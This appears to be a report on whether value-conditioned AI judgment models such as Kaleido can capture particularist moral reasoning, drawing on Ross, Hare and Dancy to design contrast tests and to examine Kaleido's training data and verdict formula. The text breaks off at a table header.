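# Whether value-conditioned judgment models can capture particularist moral reasoning

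## What value-conditioned judgment models are, and why particularists would doubt them

A value-conditioned judgment model is an AI system that reaches or explains a moral verdict using an explicit set of values, such as honesty or loyalty, which it scores for the case at hand. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) introduced one such model, Kaleido. Moral particularism is a family of philosophical views which deny that principles are the best way to understand morality. The opposing family of views is called generalism. Many particularists hold that a consideration that counts against one act may count in favour of another, or have no bearing on it. They would therefore object to a system that judges by a list of values, because on their view nobody can settle in advance what honesty will contribute to the next case.

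### A lie and a bluff

Ruth falsely tells her friend Tom that she is ill to get out of helping him move house on Saturday. On Sunday they play a card game in which each player in turn lays a card face down and names it, truly or falsely, and the other decides whether to challenge. Both know the rules and have agreed to play. Ruth lays a four and says "queen".

A value-conditioned model would judge the Saturday lie in three steps. First, it lists the values that bear on the act: honesty, loyalty to a friend, and Ruth's need for a free day. Second, it gives each a valence, meaning whether it counts for the act, against it, or either way. Honesty and loyalty count against the lie, and the free day counts for it. Third, it combines them into a verdict, its overall judgment of the act. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honesty weighs 3, loyalty 2 and the free day 1. The sum is −3 − 2 + 1 = −4,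 so the verdict is that Ruth acted wrongly.

In the card game, too, Ruth tells a friend something she knows to be false. If honesty always counts against a lie, and always by the same amount, the model must assign the bluff −3 again. Adding, say, 2 for the pleasure of the game and 2 for playing it as agreed brings the total to +1, so the model classes the bluff as permissible. But if the game is dull, the pleasure falls to 0, the total drops to −1, and the model classes the bluff as wrong. Dullness may give Ruth a reason to stop playing, but it doesn't make her bluff even slightly wrong.

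The problem is the −3, which was inappropriate even when the verdict was right. Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, illustrates this with a Taiwanese card game called Bluffing, in which telling lies is part of the play. Tsu argues that a lie in this game is "not only not wrong but also not wrong-making at all".

A model could avoid this mistake by leaving honesty off the list when the case is a game, or by marking it as neutral. It would then have to detect that this is a game, that Tom has agreed to it, and that his agreement matters to honesty. It would have to do the same for many other circumstances that no designer wrote down. Even if a bluff is not a lie and honesty was never at issue, the model would have to identify what Tom agreed to before it could determine that, so it would still rely on context, and one could still ask how well it does so.

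### Outweighed reasons and absent ones

In this debate, a reason (also called a pro tanto or contributory reason) is a consideration that counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by others. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the engagement. He ought to break it, but the promise still counts against doing so. Ross observes that people in this position feel compunction and recognise a duty to make it up somehow to the person they let down.

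Ruth, however, owes Tom no apology for the bluff on Sunday evening, and he would be puzzled if she offered one. The reason against lying, which was present and decisive on Saturday, is absent from the game. Whether an apology is due is only a rough guide to whether a reason is outweighed or absent, since people can feel guilty about things they had every right to do.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, draws the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* with a case about belief. If something looks red to you, that is ordinarily a reason to believe it is red. But if you also believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy insists that the original reason is gone, not just outweighed by stronger ones.

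*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, notes that an epistemologist could reject that description and reply that the red look still supports "red", but knowledge of the drug is a further, weightier reason against it. On both accounts you end up believing that the thing is blue, so we can't tell from the conclusion alone which account is right. For the same reason, a single correct verdict about a card game is little evidence of how a model treats honesty. One has to change the other considerations, as with the dull game, and see whether a supposedly absent reason affects the verdict.

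### From Ross to Dancy

Ross argued against the view, which he found in G. E. Moore, that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and another act would produce 1,001 units for someone else, Ross thought it obvious that such a small gain wouldn't justify breaking the promise. He held that keeping promises matters in its own right, and his provisional list of duties also includes repairing the wrongs one has done, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring people.

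He called these *prima facie* duties. An act is a *prima facie* duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross compared these duties to forces in mechanics. Gravity tends to move a body in one direction, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, the right act is the one, among those open to the agent, with the "greatest balance" of *prima facie* rightness over *prima facie* wrongness.

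This is close to what a value-conditioned model does when it adds up supporting and opposing values. The large difference is that Ross thought no general rules could be given for comparing the strength of these duties. He compared the final judgment to judging a poem beautiful on the whole, which nobody does by reasoning logically from its separate merits and defects. His theory therefore includes a list of considerations and the direction in which each counts, but no fixed weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) accordingly classifies him as a generalist about *prima facie* duty and apparently a particularist about what one ought to do overall.

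Ross held that the duty not to lie comes from an implicit undertaking, which people give when they enter into conversation or write books that purport to be history and not fiction. Ruth gave no such undertaking when she sat down to play, so on this account the duty never arises. Yet a few pages later Ross also writes that a remark tends to be wrong in virtue of being deliberately untrue, which would apply to the bluff as well as the Saturday lie. The card game therefore refutes only this second, cruder view.

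R. M. Hare, writing from the 1950s onward, approached principles through the logic of moral language. His central idea was universalizability. In *Descriptive Meaning*, Hare (1963) argues that whoever makes a judgment about one subject is committed to the same judgment about any subject that is similar in the relevant respects. If Ruth may bluff Tom, then Tom, in the same game, may bluff Ruth. Such a commitment can be very narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he separated two distinctions that others had confused. A rule is universal if it refers to no individuals, and general if it covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth" but much more specific.

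Hare also explained how principles acquire exceptions, and "Never say what is false" was among his examples of a principle that people first learn in provisional form. *The Language of Morals* (Hare 1952) compares this process to learning to drive. A learner accepts the rule that one signals before stopping. When a child leaps in front of the car, the learner keeps both hands on the wheel, and from then on the rule has an exception for emergencies. A follower of Hare could treat the bluff in the same way, by adding an exception for games to the rule about falsehood.

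Dancy described the conclusions of his *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the mirror image of Hare's. He thought universalizability rested on an assumption he called atomism, which he also found in Ross: a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason on the same side in every case. He defended holism instead, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. Whether Hare was an atomist is open to dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the driving example gives some support to the view that he wasn't. In Hare's account, the whole principle stays constant, with its exceptions written in, and this does not require a false statement to count against an act in every setting.

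The encyclopedia's example of holism is a funny remark. That a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason against making it, or no reason either way. Its humour counts in favour if the audience will enjoy the joke, and counts for more if an unduly sombre mood needs breaking. If the joke is also offensive, its humour may not be a reason to make it at all, in which case someone who holds back loses nothing worth having.

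Holism claims only that a consideration that is a reason in one case could count differently in another, so some considerations may in fact never change. A value that kept the same valence through a thousand test cases would therefore not refute holism, though it would show that a fixed valence did no harm in those cases.

### How strong the particularist's cases are

The Harvard handout collects several of Dancy's examples. Pleasure ordinarily counts in favour of an action, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against it. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. If an author has already published two articles on a topic in a journal, Dancy takes that as a reason both for and against accepting a third. On this view, even honesty can count against an action. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's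 particularism*, gives the example of willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth, which would be regrettable even if the truth were as trivial as the time of day.

One can resist by denying the intuition. A utilitarian who thinks that pleasure is always good will say that Joe's fun counts in favour of squishing worms, and that our distaste is really for Joe. Someone could similarly argue that the bluff has a slight fault, which the point of the game outweighs, but this is hard to believe when both players chose the game.

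A more promising response is that Dancy has described only part of the reason. The full reason against the Saturday lie might be that Ruth deceived someone who had not agreed to it, and this may well count against an act wherever it occurs. Dancy answers with the example of promises. Someone first says that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised, then adds that the promised act must not be immoral, and then that the promise must not have been extracted by duress. The reason keeps growing, and most of what is added does not favour the act. The absence of duress, for example, is an enabler, a background fact that lets the promise be a reason but is not itself a reason to keep it. The handout's practical reply is that for any of Dancy's cases it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions. If that holds widely, a designer could hope to write the conditions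 down, which would be impossible if they ran on without end.

Some generalists accept that ordinary facts can count differently in different cases, but hold that virtues always count the same way. On a view that Dancy attributes to Roger Crisp, the fact that an act is honest, just, generous or helpful is always a reason to do it. The entries in a value-conditioned model look much more like Crisp's virtues than like plain facts such as "she said something false", so the model fits the form of generalism that is easiest to defend. Dancy rejects even this form. He says that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. Readers who see some merit in the gesture will side with Crisp, and the example gives them little reason to change their minds.

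### When a system answers by citing values

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system whether she should feel bad about bluffing Tom in Sunday's game. If the system counts dishonesty as a reason against the bluff, but one outweighed by the pleasure of the game, she will get the correct verdict that on balance she did nothing wrong. The advice will still be poor, because the explanation will imply that she wronged Tom a little, and on Ross's account of outweighed duties she should then feel some compunction and would owe him something.

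The list of values is also the part of such a system that a user can inspect and a developer can adjust. Suppose the developer thinks the model is too lenient about lies like the one on Saturday and raises the weight of honesty from 3 to 5. The bluff in the enjoyable game now comes to −5 + 2 + 2 = −1, so the model judges that wrong as well. A user who reads that honesty counted against the bluff but was outweighed should expect a different answer about the dull game. If the answer stays the same, the user has reason to suspect that the verdict did not come from the list.

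A machine might still learn to judge as particularists think people do. Dancy allows that people learn from past cases. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make to a sentence, with no core meaning behind them all. A system trained on very many cases might learn something similar about honesty. Particularists object to valences fixed in advance, so a model that works out the valence afresh for each case may escape their objection. But if its reading of the case already settles the valence, it is unclear what the list of values still contributes.

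The rest of this report follows the steps of a test. The tester first chooses which particularist claim to test, because a model can fail one and pass another, and then writes down exactly how the model gets from values to a verdict. With that description, the tester can work out what the model could represent at best. The tester then writes contrast cases like the lie and the bluff, decides how to score the answers, and looks inside the model for whatever drives its verdicts. Choosing a design comes last because it depends on the results of these steps.

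## Choosing the particularist claim to test

Philosophers who call themselves particularists hold several different views. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity, who is sympathetic to particularism, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether moral principles have exceptions, and whether reasons can change sides, so that what counts for an act in one case counts against it in another. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that any finite principle leads from the plain facts to the right verdict every time, yet they argue that reasons never change sides. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend such principles but allow that reasons can change sides. If a tester reported only that a model had "passed particularism", readers could not tell which of these views the result supported.

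Five claims are worth keeping apart:

- Features. A plain descriptive feature of an act, such as its being a false statement, can count against one act, in favour of another, and not at all in a third.
- Values. The same goes for what thick concepts name, such as honesty or cruelty.
- Context. Features change their contribution because of background facts that are not themselves reasons.
- Principles. No finite set of principles captures every moral truth.
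- Skill. Good moral judgment is a perceptual or practical ability, and does not consist in applying principles.

### Features and their background

The claim about features has a weak form and a strong one. Cullity defends the weak form, on which some features can change whether they count for or against an act, and others never do. Your enjoyment of an evening at the pub is a reason to go, but a sadist's enjoyment of hurting someone is no reason to continue. But he argues that making other people suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act, even if the victim is an evil megalomaniac whom somebody must hurt to save the world. The strong form is holism, on which any reason could change whether it counts for or against an act.

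Cullity found his unchanging feature by taking the cases in which enjoyment is not a reason and adding the motive to the description. Whether a feature counts differently from case to case therefore depends on how finely one describes it. A tester has to fix the description before writing any cases, or a model's defender can always refine it afterwards.

We can test this claim by holding the feature fixed, changing the background, and seeing whether the feature's contribution changes.

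Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) distinguishes several roles that a background fact can play. An enabler, such as the absence of duress, allows another fact to be a reason, and a disabler prevents it from being one. An intensifier makes a reason stronger and an attenuator makes it weaker. In an example from the handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, a woman's being in trouble is a reason for me to help her, and my being the only other person around intensifies that reason. The handout adds "flippers", which turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. Cecchini (2020), in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, uses physical ability as an example of an enabler. Someone who can't run because of a recent injury has no reason to chase an escaping pickpocket, so being able to run enables the theft to be a reason to give chase.

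Unlike reasons, these background facts do nothing on their own. Being the only person around gives you no reason to cross the street unless somebody over there needs help. Four cases can show whether a model captures this difference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its support for crossing is 0 when the woman is fine, whether the street is busy or empty, 2 when she is in trouble on a busy street, and 5 when she is in trouble on an empty one. The empty street adds 3 if she is in trouble and nothing if she isn't, as an intensifier should. If it added 3 whether or not she was in trouble, the model would be treating an empty street as a reason in itself.

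Disablers are harder to write because an outweighed reason looks much like a disabled one. Cecchini imagines that a woman will die unless someone breaks a pharmacy window and takes a drug, and calls the danger to her life a defeating condition of the reason against stealing. But the thief would surely owe the pharmacist for the window and the drug. That debt suggests that the reason against stealing still applied but was outweighed, like the promise in Ross's example of the accident. Duress is a better test case because someone who breaks a promise extorted at knifepoint owes the extorter nothing.

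Those who count enablers as part of the reason would say that the full reason to go to the pub is that you would enjoy it without malice. Cullity thinks this confuses a reason with the absence of something that would cancel it. If birds damage the grapes in a vineyard where the neighbouring trees never flower before the harvest, nobody would explain this year's damage by the lack of early blossom, even though blossom would have drawn the birds away. Likewise, malice would have cancelled the reason to go to the pub, but its absence needn't be part of that reason. The dispute matters less for testing than it seems, because a model that stored "enjoyment without malice" as one feature and a model that stored "enjoyment" with an enabler could give identical answers to every case. The answers can show that background facts interact with reasons, but not whether each fact is part of a reason or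 an enabler in Dancy's sense.

### Factual and evaluative flips

A value-conditioned model's label for a value can change in two ways. In a factual flip, the label changes because the act no longer serves the value. In an evaluative flip, the act still serves the value, but this now counts against the act instead of for it. These terms are not standard in philosophy, but the distinction comes up throughout the dispute about values.

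As an example of a factual flip, suppose Ruth tells Tom she is ill. Honesty supports what she says if she has a fever and opposes it if she is well. Honesty favours truthfulness and opposes deceit in both versions; only her health differs. Or suppose Tom bakes his neighbour a walnut cake. Kindness supports the gift, but if Tom knows the neighbour is allergic to walnuts, the cake is no longer a kindness and the label should change. Someone who thinks kindness always counts in favour of an act would expect this flip as confidently as Dancy would.

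Evaluative flips are rarer. Fairness is a reason for an aunt to check that she is spending the same on each of her nephews' Christmas presents. Suppose a man sees a scarf that would delight his oldest friend, but stops to check that buying it would keep his spending equal across all his friends. His check is just as even-handed, but it seems to make his conduct worse. The scarf case is adapted from *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, where Sandis (2021) thinks it would be vicious to make sure that an impromptu gift to a beloved friend preserved justice among one's friends.

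The other example uses honesty. A postman asks Tom where the family upstairs has gone, and Tom answers truthfully that they are in the cellar. Here, honesty makes his answer better. If a Gestapo officer hunting the family asks the same question, the same answer is just as honest, but a particularist may say that its honesty now makes it worse.

Others would describe the officer's case differently. A follower of Ross would say that honesty still supports the true answer but that the danger to the family outweighs it. Cullity holds that we have no reason not to lie to a murderer at the door. On his account, deceiving people is objectionable because we should respect their ends, but the murderer's end deserves no respect. All three views imply that Tom should not tell, though they give honesty different labels (supports, neutral, opposes), so scoring the verdict would not show which view the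 model fits. A neutral label would also support the claim about values, provided that the model still classifies the answer as honest.

Factual flips don't test the claim about values. They show that plain facts, such as a fever or an allergy, affect whether an act serves a value, which nobody disputes. On one natural reading, even Ruth's bluff belongs with these cases. According to Cullity, Crisp replies to cases like it that lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not. On that reading, the bluff supports the claim about features but has no bearing on the claim about values. A tester could therefore collect a hundred cases of games, jokes and fiction and still have no evidence about values.

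A single label per value can't separate the two kinds of flip, so the tester needs to ask whether the act serves the value and whether serving it counts for or against the act. If the model says the act serves the value in both cases but changes its answer to the second question, the flip is evaluative. The tester should be suspicious if every value on the list flips at once, since the model may be basing the labels on its verdict.

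### Who thinks values change sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts, such as kind, courageous and cruel, with thin ones, such as right and bad. Dancy takes the most radical position on thick concepts. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism quotes him as holding that "almost all the standard thick concepts" vary in their relevance. But in a later passage that Sandis quotes, Dancy says that lewdness is generally undesirable and that unusual circumstances always explain the exceptions. He applies the same idea to the courageous, the honest and the amusing. A model that fitted this view would rarely flip such values, and only in unusual situations.

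Other philosophers in the same tradition hold more limited views. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept that an act's being just is a reason in its favour. They reject principles that lead from plain facts to reasons, but accept some that lead from one moral notion to another. Cullity leans the same way about notions such as fairness, rights and stealing, which already contain an evaluation. He finds the variation instead in considerations such as enjoyment, promises and lies, which he calls presumptive reasons because each is a reason unless something undermines it.

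According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Stangl holds that each virtue aims at a target and that a vice is a tendency to miss one. Mercy can make an act worse if it helps explain why the agent badly missed the target of justice. A vice always counts against an act because it always misses some target. If Stangl is right, a good model could sometimes treat mercy or honesty as counting against an act, but should always treat cruelty as counting against one. Dancy's early work, by contrast, allows that an act's cruelty may not count against it at all.

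Sandis distinguishes character from action. "Be honest" holds without exception as advice about what sort of person to become, but it doesn't follow that honesty counts in favour of every honest act. Raisins that would improve a cake are still good raisins when they spoil a pizza. Likewise, justice is still a virtue even when being just makes a particular act worse. A tester could ask a value-conditioned model about both acts and traits. On this view, the model's labels should vary from case to case because they concern acts, but its answers about whether honesty is a good trait should not.

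Another worry is that a model's label might change because of how people use a word, not because of the behaviour it describes. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, describes thick terms as somehow holding evaluation and description together. Some philosophers argue that these terms convey praise in one setting and blame in another, and conclude that the evaluation is not part of their meaning. Väyrynen answers that one common sort of example fails to show any such variation. In later work he nevertheless treats the evaluation as something speakers imply. People who use "lewd" tend to disapprove of the sexually explicit, so choosing it over a neutral word implies disapproval. A language model learns from how people write, and it might change its label for lewdness only because reviewers of bawdy comedies use the word as a compliment. Describing the behaviour without the thick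 word would help to rule this out.

An opponent can also resist any evaluative flip by denying that the act served the value. Christine Swanton holds that an act's kindness or justice can make it wrong, and Sandis asks why we shouldn't say instead that such acts are not cases of virtue. One could say that the man with the scarf was being fussy, not fair, because fairness has no place among gifts to friends. That would make the example a factual flip. It is hard to see how any case could make a determined opponent give up this position. A tester therefore has to write down in advance what counts as serving each value, in terms that don't depend on whether the act was a good one. For fairness, that might be treating everyone concerned by the same rule.

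### Why changing reasons don't rule out principles

A model that passes every test so far might still be following a set of rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, the best-known defenders of generalism, illustrate this point with Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, requires us to act only on maxims that we could will as universal law. On their reading of him, the fact that an act would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with that principle. Otherwise it counts for nothing. Whether happiness counts in an act's favour therefore varies with context, as holism allows, but a principle determines when it does.

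Holton makes the same point with a compost heap, whose worms thrive at a certain acidity. Adding something strongly alkaline helps a heap that is too acidic but harms one that is already alkaline. A rule that covers both cases is still easy to write down, as long as it mentions both the material and the state of the heap, including how much there is of each and how many worms there are to eat it. Holton concludes that a particularist needs a further premise, that infinitely many considerations can matter.

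Dancy replied that if reasons are as changeable as holism says, any exact principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents", and moral philosophy would have little reason to spend its time looking for them. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply were being non-malicious pleasure, pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, and the principle recording this would be no accident. They don't need that theory to be true. It is enough that changing reasons are compatible with it, and on this point they seem right. (Selim Berker's objection, that particularists can't explain what a reason is once they deny any statable rule for combining reasons, is a separate matter.)

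So what would bear on the claim about principles? Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, follows McKeever and Ridge in distinguishing five versions of opposition to principles:

- there are no true moral principles;
- we have no good reason to believe in any;
- no finite set of them captures all moral truths;
- we ought not to rely on them;
- moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of them.

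The version about finite sets is the least testable, though it sounds the most relevant to a computer. No finite number of cases could confirm it, because the next case might always fit the rules, and a model's success on those cases could not refute it either.

An imaginary model that judged every possible case correctly would be a finite object whose program, together with a full description of a case, would fix the verdict. It would look like the finite set of principles that particularists say cannot exist. Many of them could still object that a billion numerical weights are not principles. Particularists and their opponents already agree that a true generalization doesn't count as a principle if it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

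A tester can write down the rules that seem to account for a model's correct answers, check whether they predict the correct answers to new cases, and count how many exceptions each new batch requires. If the list of exceptions soon stopped growing, that would count in favour of generalism about that area of morality. Continued growth would be some evidence against it, although it might only mean that the rules were badly chosen.

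### Principles with exceptions built in

Two views let a particularist keep principles. The first, which Holton calls "principled particularism", differs from generalism in the order of two quantifiers. Where X is a finite set of true principles and v is a true moral verdict, the generalist asserts ∃X ∀v, meaning that every verdict follows from one set, given the facts. Holton denies this but accepts ∀v ∃X, meaning that every verdict follows from some set, though the sets differ from case to case. He compares this to arithmetic. Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths of arithmetic, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or can't be learned.

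Further facts can overturn any moral argument, but adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. Holton reconciles the two by adding a premise, "That's it", which means that no further true principle and facts supersede the ones in the argument. He includes the same clause in the principle. An example is: "This is a killing. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it. That's it. So you shouldn't do this." If the killing turns out to be in self-defence, the argument is still valid, but the premise "That's it" was false, and a fuller argument replaces this one.

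Holton worries about triviality here. One could supersede any false principle by taking a true one that contradicts it and adding an unnecessary clause such as "and grass is green". The false principle's "that's it" would then never hold, and the principle would count as true because nothing could falsify it. Holton proposes that nothing with an unnecessary clause should count as a principle, though he admits that he hasn't worked out the details.

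The idea translates well into a test. When a model lists honesty, loyalty and a free day and then gives a verdict, the verdict in effect assumes that nothing else matters. The model should withdraw the verdict when the tester adds a fact that supersedes it, and keep the verdict when the tester adds an irrelevant fact, such as that grass is green. Doing only one of these proves little, because a model might change its answer whenever the text changes, or never change it at all.

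Mark Lance and Margaret Little prefer defeasible generalizations. On their account, "lying is wrong" means that lying is wrong under privileged conditions, and conditions can fail to be privileged in more than one way. There may be a murderer at the door, or we may be playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their view, the point of the generalization is lost. This seems to describe Ruth's bluff better than Holton's account does. Holton would need another principle that overrides the one about lying, whereas Lance and Little can say that the one about lying has no bearing on it.

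According to Thériault, Dancy objected that such generalizations don't settle what the exceptional cases are like, explain them, or guide anyone who meets one. The objection also has some force against a model, because the generalization that lies are normally wrong won't help it recognise an exception, such as a lie told in a game.

Still, defaults address an objection that bare holism doesn't. Critics complain that particularism leaves the moral landscape "flat", because without general truths there is no more reason to think a lie matters than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, reviews attempts to avoid flatness, including defeasible generalizations and thick concepts, and judges that they all fail. He adds that particularists can accept this, since people only ever decide about the situation in front of them and need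 only know what matters there. But models often face very short descriptions, where the disagreement would show. Given only "he lied to her", a model with defaults should count the lie against the act, while a model without them should reply that it can't tell.

### Judgment as a skill

John McDowell held that people who know what to do know it by being the sort of person who sees situations in a certain way, not by applying universal principles. Dancy once described the virtuous person's skill as a "contentless ability" to tell what matters when it matters. This claim is about how someone arrives at a judgment, so correct answers are only indirect evidence for it. Generalists point out that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. They also don't think moral judgment is mechanical. McKeever and Ridge too reject principles that anyone could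 apply like an algorithm, according to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

McKeever and Ridge argue that the skill presupposes a pattern. A wise person judges reliably in new circumstances, and they think this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Some of their critics reply that this overstates how reliable wise people are, since even they may fail when circumstances are utterly new. A model's success on fairly familiar cases is therefore compatible with both views.

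The test should check whether the model notices the morally important fact in a plain story that names no values and also contains unimportant facts. The story should include acts that nobody has yet performed, since moral judgment has to come before action to be of any use. In a value-conditioned model, most of the noticing would happen in the step that lists the values, so a tester who supplied the list would be doing the difficult part for the model. If the model succeeds without being given principles, then stated principles are not necessary for judging well. Finding out whether it has learned unstated ones would require examining its internals.

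### Which claim to start with

The claims about features and context are the best to test first. Followers of Kant can accept that a plain feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another, so a model that treats every falsehood alike fails by generalist standards too. The claim about values matters more for a system whose entries are values, but a model that fails this test fails only by the standards of certain philosophers, whom the tester should name. In the table, "as predicted" means that the model behaves as it should if the claim is true.

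| Claim | Test | If the model behaves as predicted | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features change valence | Keep one plain feature, change the background, and compare its contribution | The model doesn't give the feature a fixed valence; it may still follow a rule with conditions | It misjudges cases that most particularists and many generalists agree on |
| Values change valence | Ask whether the act serves the value, then whether serving it counts for or against | It makes evaluative flips, as Dancy expects; if only virtues flip, it fits Stangl | It may still fit Crisp, or McNaughton and Rawling on justice |
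| Context works through enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators | Cross a reason with a background fact in four cases | Background facts alter reasons without acting as reasons themselves | It treats background facts as extra reasons, or ignores them |
| No finite set of principles captures moral truth | Write rules from one batch of cases and count the exceptions in the next | A list that keeps growing is weak evidence for the claim | A list that stops growing favours principles in that area only |
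| Good judgment is a skill | Give new stories that name no values and hide the fact that matters | It can judge well without stated principles; it may have unstated ones | It depends on someone else to point out what matters |

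## Writing down how the model turns values into a verdict

A written description of a value-conditioned model should let a reader work out its verdict by hand from its intermediate scores. It must cover the input text, the source of the list of values, the scores each value receives, and the rule that combines them. Kaleido, which *Value Kaleidoscope* introduced, is a good model to practise on because its developers published their code, prompts and many raw outputs. It dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, but newer systems still use the same parts.

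### The training data

Kaleido was trained on a dataset called ValuePrism. Its developers started with 1.3 million queries that the public had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier AI model that outputs a moral judgment of any act a user describes. They removed questions, badly formed entries and anything unrelated to morality, and limited toxic and sexual material. This left about 31,000 situations, typically short phrases such as "Gambling with my boss".

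GPT-4 was then prompted to list any values, rights and duties that people might consider relevant to the situation, even if they conflicted. For each entry, it had to write an explanation of one to three sentences and say whether the entry supported the act, opposed it, or could do either. This produced about 218,000 entries, or seven per situation: 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties. Many repeat, and the 98,000 values include only about 4,200 different ones. The whole dataset cost $1,043.80 to generate.

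GPT-4 labelled honesty separately for each situation, and Kaleido was given no rule that honesty always supports or always opposes an act. The particularist objection to valences fixed in advance therefore doesn't apply directly. The important question is how well Kaleido learned to judge a value's valence case by case.

A value in ValuePrism can be labeled "either" just because the description leaves out a fact. For using a friend's coupon, GPT-4 marked honesty as "either", explaining that the act may be honest if the friend allowed it and dishonest if not. Adding that fact one way or the other would produce a factual flip, but honesty would still count in the same direction. A tester who took every "either" to mean that the value itself can count for or against an action would find far too much particularism in the data.

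### Four tasks for one model

Kaleido's developers turned these entries into 1.1 million examples of four tasks and trained a single language model on all of them. The main version has 3 billion parameters.

- Generation: given a situation, write a value, right or duty that bears on it.
- Relevance: given a situation and one value, say whether the value bears on it.
- Valence: given a situation and one value, answer "supports", "opposes" or "either".
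- Explanation: given a situation and one value, write a sentence or two connecting them.

Kaleido handles one value at a time. When it labels honesty, its input doesn't include the other values on the list or the explanation it will write for honesty. GPT-4, by contrast, had written each explanation before the label.

The relevance task trains Kaleido to classify whether a value is relevant to a situation, but its training examples have a weakness. The positive examples are values that GPT-4 listed for the situation, and the negative examples are values that it listed for some other situation. For example, the training data label punctuality as irrelevant to "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does".

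A classifier can reject most such pairs by topic alone, since dinner and punctuality have little to do with each other. These pairs give it little training on the distinction that matters for Ruth's bluff. Honesty fits the topic there, because she is telling Tom something false, but it may have no bearing on whether she acts well. To teach that distinction, the developers would have needed negative examples in which a value fits the topic but a detail of the case makes it irrelevant. Some of the borrowed negatives must also be wrong, because GPT-4's lists were incomplete and a value from another situation may apply.

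One output in *Value Kaleidoscope* shows what this kind of learning could lead to. For "Showing my blind child a picture", Kaleido listed inclusivity, education, creativity and the right to access information, all as supporting the act. These are sensible values to list for showing a child a picture, and several of the explanations even mention that the child is blind, but none includes the obvious fact that the child can't see the picture. GPT-4 did better on a similar case in the training data, giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, where it marked empathy as opposing the gift. One example of each proves little, but testers should look for contrasts like this.

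### From a hundred candidates to a short list

To judge a new act, the full system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties. It then scores each for relevance and, working from the most relevant to the least, discards any that fall below a threshold or resemble one it has already kept. The main version ends up with about eight on average, compared with seven for GPT-4.

The developers set the thresholds by searching for the settings that best reproduced GPT-4's lists. The line between relevant and irrelevant therefore has no independent moral justification. The relevance filter does seem to help, though. When crowdworkers compared lists for 200 situations, Kaleido's beat GPT-4's 55.5% of the time with the filter and 51.9% without it.

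The check for resemblance compares values only with other values, rights with rights, and duties with duties. The same consideration can therefore enter the list three times, as a value, a right, and a duty, which affects the verdict.

### The formula

Kaleido's developers mainly wanted to show people the competing values in a situation, but they also added a way to reach a verdict:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

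Here *a* is the act and *v* is an entry on the list. R(v|a) is the entry's relevance, the probability that the classifier assigns to "relevant". V(v|a) is its valence. Kaleido gives separate probabilities to "supports", "opposes" and "either", so the natural way to compute the formula is as three sums, one for each label, with the largest deciding the verdict. If a test allows no neutral answer, the developers set "either" to zero.

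The code that accompanies *Value Kaleidoscope* includes a scored example, cycling to work instead of driving. It lists eight entries, and putting them through the formula gives 5.37 for "supports", 0.74 for "opposes" and 1.81 for "either", so Kaleido's verdict is "supports". The environment appears as a value, a right and a duty, which together contribute 2.98 of the 5.37. Health appears twice and contributes another 1.97. Cycling may well be a good idea, but the formula counts the same reason again each time it appears under another name.

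The relevance scores in this example all lie between 0.98 and 1.00, so they weight the entries almost equally. Even if they varied more, they would not measure how much each value matters. R(v|a) expresses the classifier's confidence that a value bears on the act, and it can be equally confident that honesty bears on a compliment about a bad haircut and on perjury. Kaleido's formula has no number for a value's importance, which is what the made-up weights in Ruth's case at the start stood for. It works more like a vote among the entries, in which a grave consideration can outvote several trivial ones only if it appears on the list more than once. The prompt to GPT-4 described duties as weighty reasons that competing concerns do not easily override, but the formula treats a duty the same as any other entry.

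### Ruth's lie and her bluff in numbers

Suppose Kaleido gave Ruth's two acts the following scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Act | Entry | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
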